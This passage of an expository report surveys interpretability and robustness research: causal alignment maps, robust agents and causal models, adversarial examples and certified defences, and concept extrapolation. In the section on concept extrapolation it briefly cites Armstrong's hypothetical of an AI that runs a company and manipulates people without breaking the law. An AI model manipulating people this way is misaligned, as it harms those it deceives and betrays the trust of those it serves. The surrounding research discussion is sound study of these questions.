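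The result depends heavily on which alignment maps are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with unrestricted maps, essentially any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof requires that the network solve the task, have enough neurons in the right order, and have a countable set of possible inputs. At every layer, different inputs must also produce different activations, and each possible output must be reachable from some activation. Since every input has its own activations, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs from their activations, compute the output the algorithm would give, and set activations that make the network produce that output.

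Their experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. The test sentences were like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Language models with random weights appeared to implement the algorithm perfectly when the alignment maps were nonlinear. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model improved at the task.

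However, the nonlinear maps did badly when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. They had learned to handle the training names instead of learning the model's general method, if it had one. Like a probe, an alignment map is fitted to data, so it can fail outside its training distribution.

Allowing only linear maps has some empirical support, but it does not rule out false matches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, though smaller networks do. In a follow-up, *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that a linear map can still produce a false match by joining two unrelated directions in the network.

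Suppose one coordinate, g, is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and the network never uses it. Another coordinate, n, makes the next verb plural when it is positive, and it is −1 in all the test sentences because their subjects are singular. An alignment map can use the coordinates g and v = n − 2g. In a sentence about a man, v is −1 + 2 = 1. If a researcher copies g = +1 from a sentence about a woman and keeps v at 1, then n = v + 2g becomes 3 and the verb becomes plural. The alignment map created this connection between g and the verb, but the test could make it look as if the network chooses plural verbs for women.

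The researchers found maps of this kind in Pythia-1B, a real language model. They also found one in Llama-3.1-8B for a more plausible variable, whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Changing that variable changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map had identified, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model adds in some other way, though it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

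An intervention test can therefore rule out a proposed reading of a concept more firmly than it can confirm one. To support a reading, the alignment map should work on new kinds of input, fail on a network with random weights, and identify dimensions the model needs for the task. Even then, the test shows how the network responds to an internal value, not whether that value matches the outside world.

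### What a robust agent must have learned

One can infer what an agent must know from how well it copes with changes in its environment, without examining its internals. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that makes optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, such as setting a variable to a fixed value, and random mixtures of such interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred, but it can't retrain.

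Their proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a tank is full or empty without seeing the gauge, and wins only if it is right. We want to know the probability p that the tank is full after some repair, and we suspect that p is above 1/2. We tell the agent that the repair happens with probability q, and that otherwise somebody empties the tank. An optimal agent bets on "full" when qp is greater than 1/2, so if it switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with many mixtures of interventions reveals how all the variables that affect the agent's success depend on each other, including those the agent never observes.

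The result also holds approximately. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing. For small losses, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the loss. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any such change. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms.

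The theorem covers "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities and rewards. In one exception, a variable changes only the spread of the outcomes, not their average. The variable never affects which decision is best, so the agent's decisions can't reveal it. Such exceptions may still be common in practice, because environments produced by engineering or evolution aren't drawn at random from that space.

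The theorem gives some hope of recovering a human concept from an agent's behaviour. If the concept is one of the variables that affect the agent's success, and the agent copes with all the relevant changes, including ones that never occurred in training, its behaviour across those changes contains enough information to recover how the concept relates to the other variables.

However, "learned a causal model" means only that one could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The theorem doesn't imply that the concept's current value appears in the agent's features, or that a simple probe could find it. It also assumes that the concept is already one of the named variables, and that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect they could drop the second condition.

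Robustness is the hardest condition to check. Perfect performance under P doesn't establish it, and finding out whether an agent copes with a stuck gauge requires testing it with one. The agent's goals matter too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) extends this line of work to agents that pursue many goals over several steps. It proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world, so recovering a concept about long-term consequences from its behaviour isn't guaranteed to be possible.

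## Adversarial inputs and exceptions of tiny probability

An adversary chooses a state instead of drawing one from a distribution, so a low error rate no longer limits how often a decoder fails. Choosing the best of n samples multiplies an error rate by at most n, but this bound doesn't apply to someone who constructs an input. The decoder is vulnerable if the exception set contains a state the adversary can produce, such as an ordinary photograph with changes too small for a person to notice.

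Suppose a decoder on the unit square is wrong only on the vertical line u = 1/2. Its error rate is zero under the uniform distribution. But 10% of the square lies within 0.05 of the line, so an adversary who can move inputs by 0.05 can make the decoder fail 10% of the time. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this kind of measure *robust risk*. It is the worst loss at any point within a fixed distance of an input, averaged over inputs drawn from P.

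An exception close to a given input may still be hard to find. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates whether a failure exists nearby from whether a particular procedure can find it. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no failure exists nearby. Zhao contrasts such searches with a *certificate*, a proof that no input within a stated distance changes the answer.

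### Improbable but dense

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image could make an accurate network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered images *adversarial examples*. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that test sets did not reveal these images because they have "extremely low probability", even though they are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies close to virtually every test image.

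Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, make the analogy explicit with a classifier meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A number drawn uniformly from an interval is irrational with probability one, so the classifier is almost surely right. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so an adversary can always find an error nearby. A participant in the discussion recorded in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) observed that errors on a dense set need not affect a classifier's average error. The note-taker agreed, but suggested that it would be hard to prove that adversarial images of dogs include a countable dense set.

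Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained why a network would learn such a strange rule. Continuity is a more basic obstacle to the analogy with the rational numbers. If a network's scores vary continuously and it is wrong with some margin at one state, it is also wrong throughout a small ball around that state, as long as the concept doesn't change there. Such an adversarial example is therefore either a rare state or part of an unvisited region, and can't belong to the thin set that the analogy requires.

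### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a case where they knew the data distribution exactly. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The concept is which sphere a point lies on. A decoder can determine this perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the centre exceeds, say, 1.15.

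A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate is below about 1.5 in ten million, with 95% confidence.

They then searched for errors deliberately, starting from random points and moving only along the sphere, so that every point they reached was a possible data point with a known label. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18. Random points were much farther from each other, and even the closest two of 10,000 drawn from the same sphere were 1.25 apart. The true average distance to an error may be smaller than 0.18, since the search doesn't always find the nearest one.

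The errors lay on the spheres, so they were rare states in the support of P. This rules out the popular explanation that adversarial examples exist only because networks behave badly away from the data. When the researchers repeated the training in up to 90 dimensions and searched for errors, they found none, although that doesn't prove there were none.

A simpler network shows how the errors arise. It squares weighted sums of the inputs and adds them up, and its decision boundary turns out to be an ellipsoid,

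α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is right about every point on both spheres exactly when each α lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1.

On the inner sphere the squares z² add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the α's. A typical point gives all 500 of them roughly similar weight, so if some exceed 1 and others are small enough to compensate, the average stays below 1 and the network is right. But at a point along a single axis with α = 1.1, the left-hand side is 1.1 and the network is wrong. An adversary can move towards such a point even though random points almost never lie near one axis.

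With unlimited training data, this network learned a perfect boundary. With a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points and had an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹ or lower, yet at least 325 of its 500 α's were outside the correct range. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started the network with a perfect boundary and continued to train it. Its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors. Training rewards confidence on typical points, so the average loss can fall even when the network becomes wrong about some points.

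In these cases the errors come from the decoder, since the input determines the concept. They also trained the simpler network with 2,000 input dimensions and only 1,000 hidden units, too few to separate the spheres perfectly. Its estimated error rates were about 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. But the hidden units depend on only 1,000 weighted sums of the input, which stay the same when the input moves in any of at least 1,000 independent directions. Lengthening an inner point's component in those directions can therefore move it to the outer sphere without changing any hidden unit. For a typical point this takes a movement of about 0.38, while the spheres are 0.3 apart. Every inner point thus has the same features as some outer point, so no decoder of these features can classify both correctly, even though the features determine the concept with an error rate of about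 one in a billion.

### Why rare errors can be close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues prove that the closeness of errors on the sphere does not depend on the network. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction ε of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because a normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99% of the time. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. With an error rate of one in a million, it gives 4.75/√500, or about 0.21.

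| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 50,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.31 | 0.031 |

Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate, from the first row to the second, only doubles the distance.

The proof starts with the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from everything else. By a known theorem, this arrangement is a *cap*, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Any single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap with probability ε must start at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)/√n above the equator. Most points lie very close to the equator, so that height is roughly their distance from the cap.

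This is an example of *concentration of measure*. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that contains at least half of it. On the sphere in 500 dimensions, about 95% of points lie within 0.09 of any equator, including the one that faces the errors.

For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives a maximum distance of 0.23, not far above the observed 0.18. The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets ranging from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. Even an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as the simple network.

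The theorem needs a positive error probability ε. As ε approaches zero, Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) grows without limit, so the formula gives no information about an exception set of probability zero. Such a set could be a single point, which is on average about 1.41 away from a random point on the sphere, or a countable dense subset of the sphere, which is at distance zero from every point. Knowing that a decoder is right almost surely therefore implies nothing about how far an adversary must move an input to cause an error.

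### Objections to the concentration account

Images may not satisfy the assumptions behind the concentration-of-measure arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a counterexample in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a set containing about 1% of the images whose average distance from the others was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. So the error rate alone does not force errors on these images to be as close as they are. Errors could be farther away because digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Training on adversarial examples has also made networks more robust without reducing their ordinary error rate, which would be impossible if robustness and error rate were tied together as they are on the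 sphere.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, test another inevitability theorem, proved by Shafahi and colleagues. It treats an image as a point in a cube, with each number between 0 and 1. Suppose a class's probability density is never more than U, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within distance r of an input with a different answer, with probability at least

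1 − U exp(−πr²) / (2πr).

If a class spreads evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and for r = 1 the probability is at least 98.6%. A distance of 1 is tiny in a cube with 27,648 dimensions, where two random points are typically about 68 apart.

Photographs of one kind of object occupy far less than half the cube. For 96 × 96 pixel images of vegetable seeds, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. The geometric mean of the box's sides was about 5% of the cube's side, so the box fills only about 0.05^27,648 of the cube's volume, which makes U extremely large. The bound is then informative only when r exceeds about 160, which is close to the length of the cube's longest diagonal, 166.

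The box is a crude estimate. The researchers had only 300 original photographs per class, so they generated at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them, and these probably vary less than all possible photographs of a seed. But for changes of the size that fool networks, the bound would be informative only if the box's typical side were over 99.9% as long as the cube's, and no plausible correction to the estimate would make it that long.

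A theorem by Pal and colleagues implies that a robust classifier can exist only if some classes are confined to a small volume. This confinement alone does not make a class safe, because a robust classifier also needs the classes to be far enough apart. That separation is hard to check for real images.

In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, vulnerability did grow with resolution, even though the theory gives no reason to expect this for such data. For one network trained to resist adversarial examples, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the seed images it had classified correctly. This fell from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400, a factor of about 30. The growth in vulnerability depends partly on the choice of measure. The total distance rose slightly, from about 2.9 to about 3.2, but the change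 was spread over 39 times as many pixel values. The average change per pixel is probably more relevant to a person looking at the picture. The researchers leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### What random noise removes

*Randomized smoothing* is a partial defence. It adds many different samples of random noise to an input, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If two decoders differ only on a thin set, their smoothed versions are identical everywhere, because the noisy copies almost surely miss that set. Smoothing also removes pockets of error that are small compared with the noise, because most noisy copies land outside the pocket, where the classifier is correct.

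Smoothing does not remove errors in large regions that contain no data. Suppose the data lie on the line y = 0, the concept is "x is positive", and the fitted rule is "2x + 3y is positive". The rule is right on the line but wrong at (1, −1), where the score 2x + 3y is −1. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate, the score's standard deviation is only about 0.36, so the rule is also wrong on 99.7% of the noisy copies. This agreement among the copies makes the error look well supported.

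The noise also provides a certificate. *Position* (2025), which argues that such certificates do not yet make a model secure, gives the usual formula. If the most common answer has probability at least p₁ under the noise and the runner-up at most p₂, the smoothed answer stays the same for every change of the input smaller than

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where σ is the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate. With two possible answers, this is σΦ⁻¹(p₁). For σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

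The formula works because noise turns the adversary's choice of input back into a change of distribution. Moving the input by a distance d shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by d. The old and new distributions overlap and have the same null sets, so the probability of an answer can change only by a limited amount. In the worst case, the classifier gives the common answer on a half-space, and the adversary moves directly away from it. The answer's probability then falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and reaches one half at d = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the method therefore applies to any classifier without modification.

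Zhao gives a different proof, based on *differential privacy*, a condition on how much a randomized procedure's output can depend on its input. Suppose a small change to the image can multiply or divide each class's expected score by at most a factor of e^ε. If the top score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, no such change can reverse their order. For ε = 0.5, e^(2ε) is about 2.7, so scores of 0.8 and 0.2, whose ratio is 4, are far enough apart. The full version also allows for a small probability that the condition fails.

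In practice one has to estimate p₁ from samples, and certifying a large radius takes many of them. Suppose σ is 0.5, there are two possible answers, and all the noisy copies agree. With 99.9% confidence, 1,000 copies certify a radius of about 1.23 and 100,000 copies certify about 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only 55%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) says that certification usually takes between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the network per input. Networks also have to be trained on noisy images, or their certified accuracy drops sharply, and this training makes them less accurate on clean ones. *LipNeXt* (2026) adds that a small share of the certificates, typically below 0.1%, may be false, and says that even this is too many when security is critical.

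A certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. At (1, −1) in the example above, smoothing would certify the wrong answer within a radius of about 0.28. The theorem about spheres applies to every classifier, including smoothed ones.

### Boundaries that run close to the data

Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples occur when the boundary between two classes extends beyond the surface containing the data and runs close to it. For example, if the data lie on the line y = 0 in the plane and the classifier checks whether x + ty is positive, every value of t gives perfect accuracy on the data, but increasing t from 0 tilts the boundary towards the data. The distance from the data point (1, 0) to the boundary is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 1 for t = 0, about 0.32 for t = 3 and 0.01 for t = 100. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the strongest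 adversarial examples appeared when the penalty on large weights was small, and a stronger penalty avoided them.

This explains why a random change of the same size is usually harmless. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that leads straight to the boundary. In a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of ±0.1, changing every input by 0.03 moves the score by about 0.17 if the signs of the changes are random, and by 9.2 if each change has the same sign as its weight.

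In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had earlier used that sum to argue that the problem arises because networks are too linear. Tanay and Griffin reply that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the sum to the score need not change. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the change needed to fool a linear classifier looked as noticeable as before. They also constructed two classes of images, distinguished by whether the right half was black or white, for which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. Changing the classifier's answer required changing the right half from black to white, which would have changed a person's answer too.

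### How much of the input space a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how far a network's version of a concept extends beyond natural examples. They considered all inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with a probability above 90%. They sampled from this set by starting with images of random noise and adjusting each one until it passed that threshold. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied and compared this with the estimate for natural images of the same class.

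One of their measures is the *participation ratio*. If the samples have variances λ₁, λ₂, … along their main directions, it equals

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Samples that vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of k. The other measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. In high dimensions it gives only a lower limit, because an accurate estimate would require an impractical number of samples.

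| Network and input size | Natural images | Inputs the network is confident about |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, 3,072 numbers | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| ResNet-50, 150,528 numbers | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, 150,528 numbers | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The table gives participation ratios. For the standard classifier, the neighbour-based measure gave about 20 dimensions for natural images and at least 500 for the network's set. CLIP matches images to descriptions, so its set contains images that closely match a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". A meaningless string of letters produced a set of about the same dimension as real descriptions.

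Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch *exponential misalignment*. If a network's "cat" set extends through almost the whole input space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Using a simplified model with ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions, they calculate that the squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 when the set has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. The average squared distance between two random points is 512.

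The explanation predicts that robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and Salvatore and colleagues found this across 18 networks. They measured robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classified correctly after a standard collection of searches had tried to cause an error by changing each value by at most 8/255. The standard classifier had an ordinary accuracy of about 95% and a robust accuracy of zero. The most robust networks had robust accuracies of around 70% but still had participation ratios of about 250. Most of the sampled images looked like noise, but in one of these robust networks the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and the participation ratios for those classes were between 80 and 140.

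The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions, which is different from dimension in the strict sense. The set of inputs with confidence above 90% contains a small ball around each of its members, so it strictly has all 3,072 dimensions in every network. So does the set of images that people would call cats, since a cat photograph with faint noise still shows a cat. The samples start as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If a tiny adjustment is enough to make the network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and the ratio must be near its maximum. A high ratio and a short distance to the set are therefore partly two measurements of the same thing, which makes the correlation between them weaker evidence that one causes the other.

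The measurements show that a network can agree with people on about 95% of test images and still confidently classify many noise images as cats. Those noise images lie far outside the support of the data. Smoothing with a small amount of noise would not remove these errors if the misclassified images fill large regions, as the results suggest.

### Rival explanations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, which forces the directions of different features to overlap. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. If an adversary activates each of those others by 0.05, each adds only 0.005 to the first feature's activation, but together they produce a false activation of 0.5. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the network can usually suppress the interference.

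They tested this in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. Such networks store more features when each is active less often, so the researchers controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features were active. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, except for a striking dip where the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition and about halved the interference between features.

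The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can yet control superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis could only compare versions with different amounts of robustness. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage, under the stronger of two search methods, the averages were 351 and 126. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that there may be other causes. If superposition is the main one, making a network more robust leaves it less capacity for everything else, because it stores fewer features.

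Some of a network's vulnerability may be present before training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks with random weights that sort inputs into two classes. They prove that, under certain conditions on depth, width and smoothness, a change of order ‖x‖/√d reverses the network's answer with probability at least 95%, where ‖x‖ is the input's length and d is its number of dimensions. For an image of 150,528 numbers, 1/√d is about 0.26%, although the theorem does not specify the constant factor.

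The proof shows that the network's score is, with high probability, no larger than some constant, that its slope in the steepest direction is at least another constant, and that the slope barely changes nearby. Moving a fixed distance in the steepest direction is therefore enough to push the score past zero. The input's length typically grows with √d, so that distance becomes a smaller fraction of it as d increases. This fits the measurements on seed images, where the total distance needed hardly changed as the resolution increased. The theorem excludes the common ReLU function, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work there. It also covers only untrained networks, and training could in principle remove the vulnerability, so the result doesn't show that trained networks must be vulnerable.

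In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation that, unlike all of these, does not treat the network's behaviour as a defect. They suggested that images contain patterns that predict the right label but people don't notice or use. A small change can replace the pattern for "dog" with the pattern for "cat" while the picture still looks like a dog. In the experiment behind this idea, which Gorton and Lewis discuss, Ilyas's team altered images slightly so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

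Gorton and Lewis think superposition can explain this too, if the changes activate interfering combinations of useful features. Salvatore and colleagues object that predictive patterns would not explain why robust networks have lower-dimensional sets for whole concepts. The explanations are at least partly compatible, since a network could rely on hidden patterns, store them in superposition and have a boundary close to the data.

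The cause of adversarial errors matters to someone who wants to read a human concept from a network's features. If the errors come from a tilted boundary or a poorly fitted decoder, stronger constraints on training can help without sacrificing accuracy. If the network relies on a pattern that predicts the label under the data distribution P, more examples from P will only reinforce it. In that case, the network has learned a concept that agrees with the human one on ordinary images, and the adversary has found an input on which the two differ.

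## What to do where the decoder or the human concept gives no reliable answer

When a network mistakes an altered photograph of a dog for a cat, people can see the mistake because the picture still looks like a dog to them. On stranger inputs, they may not know the right answer either. People developed their concepts around the situations they had met, and in other situations a concept may have no value for a decoder to recover. This report has so far assumed that the concept Y has a value in every state.

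### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* for this in 1945. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor the facts settle whether the term applies. In Waismann's example, an animal next door looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows gigantic or comes back from the dead. The established use of "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is one.

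Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. They can't close the gaps in "cat" this way, because they don't know in advance where the gaps are. Some gaps appear when things that had always occurred together begin to occur separately. "Mother" was once easy to apply because, apart from cases like adoption, the same woman produced the egg, carried the child and raised it. Medicine has since made it possible for three different women to do these things.

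"Full" has a similar gap. A full fuel tank has no room for more and holds enough fuel for the vehicle's whole range. Suppose these two properties always occur together under the data distribution P, and then somebody tops up a half-empty tank with water. The gauge reads "full", but people could reasonably disagree about whether the tank is full.

Almost-sure refinement can hold despite such a gap. If tanks containing water have probability zero under P, the decoder still matches the concept with probability one, whichever value we assign to them. But the exception set is no longer well defined, because the concept has no value in these states for the decoder's output to differ from. Under a deployment distribution where people do put water in tanks, the decoder's error rate also depends on how we extend the word to those tanks.

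*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Someone who can't open the fuel cap lacks a fact about the tank, but knowing exactly how much water is in it still leaves a person without a rule for using the word.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls it *model splintering* when the world, or someone's model of it, changes so much that concepts that used to work stop working. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines its title term as the ability to safely extend a concept or goal defined in one context to a more general one.

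In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes a continuum of cases. At one end, a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. At the other, the basic categories people use to describe the world change, and it may be quite unclear how to carry an old concept over.

Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* describes a difficult case in which an AI that runs a company manipulates people without breaking the law. The scenario also includes teddies grown from human brain tissue. The shareholders get something of value, though it may not be comparable with a higher share price. Armstrong could support or oppose the AI's actions, depending on the circumstances, and wants to know more about whether the teddies can suffer. More information might settle whether they can suffer, but perhaps not whether the AI is serving its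 shareholders.

### Three different findings

When a decoder's answer on an unfamiliar state looks doubtful, there are three things one might find.

| Finding | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder is wrong | The gauge sticks at "full", and everyone who looks inside sees an empty tank | A different decoder, or features that record more |
| People disagree | A tank is 95% full, and only some people call it full | Finding out whether they lack facts or use different cut-offs |
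| No earlier usage settles the case | Half of what is in the tank is water | A decision about how to extend the word |

Only the first is a translation error. A decoder can't mistranslate a value that doesn't exist, and if two groups use different cut-offs, the decoder may be translating one group's concept perfectly.

One can tell these cases apart by giving people all the relevant facts and asking again. If they now agree, they were missing information. If they still firmly disagree, they probably have different concepts, and one should say whose concept the decoder is meant to read. If they know the facts and are still unsure, the case may be open. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who haven't noticed the difficulty may all give the same hasty answer.

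Confusing decoder errors with cases the human concept leaves open distorts test scores. Suppose 2% of test examples are open cases, and labellers who must answer yes or no choose at random. A decoder that is right in every settled case will then score about 99%. Further training to remove the remaining errors could only teach it the labellers' guesses.

### Can the world settle what people can't?

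Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a term can have a definite reference even where its users are unsure. Their main examples were *natural kinds*, groupings such as gold or water that reflect the structure of nature rather than human interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), Putnam held that people fix such a term's reference by identifying a sample. The term then covers everything of the same kind as the sample, even if nobody yet knows what defines that kind.

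In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that even then, "water" on Earth referred only to H₂O, and that anyone on Earth who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken.

Putnam also imagines a piece of metal that passed every test for gold available to Archimedes but fails modern ones. Putnam holds that it was never gold, even in Archimedes' sense of the word. One reason is that Archimedes could have been persuaded of this. If the metal had separated into two others when melted, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold, even without a theory to explain the result.

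If this is right, a decoder that reproduces Archimedes' judgements perfectly is wrong about the metal, and so are the labels. Even unanimous human labels are then only a fallible measurement of the concept, and a case that seems open may have an answer that nobody has found yet.

Putnam recognised limits to the view. Two liquids are the same if they share their important properties, but which properties are important depends on people's interests. Martian animals might look like tigers but have a silicon-based chemistry, and whether they count as tigers depends on the context. "Jade" refers to two chemically different minerals. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. So what a word refers to depends partly on which samples were common when people established its use, and a different data distribution could have produced a different concept.

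Others doubt the view more generally. Shapiro and Roberts point out that Waismann used gold as an example of open texture, asking what people would say about a substance that passed every test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. They also argue that science is only one of people's purposes in classifying things. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists have more reason to group them with oranges. Häggqvist and Wikforss object that the theory needs natural kinds to have microscopic essences, which many philosophers of science reject. Raatikainen (2021) replies in *Natural kind terms again* that the theory is in less trouble than they suggest.

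The argument seems strongest for concepts where people would defer to further investigation. If doctors disagree about a shadow on a scan, a biopsy may show that some of them were wrong. This varies even within medicine. Putnam notes that tuberculosis has a common underlying cause, while some other diseases have turned out to be only clusters of symptoms. No laboratory test would show whether the watered tank is "really" full, and probably none would show whether a sales pitch is manipulative. In such cases people have to decide how to use the word.

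### Training decoders to disagree

If the concept does have a value on the new states, one can look for several decoders that fit the data equally well and ask people to label inputs on which the decoders disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. In its running example, all the cows in the training images stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so a decoder that recognises the animal and one that recognises the background would both be perfect in training. The correct label for one picture of a cow in the desert shows which decoder to keep.

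The method trains one network with several outputs, called *heads*, each of which has to predict the training labels correctly. On the unlabelled inputs, a penalty on the mutual information between heads pushes their predictions towards statistical independence. This works better than rewarding disagreement, because one head could give the opposite of another's answer while relying on the same property of the image. A second, optional penalty stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled input. People then label the inputs on which the heads differ most, and the head with the highest accuracy on those labels is kept.

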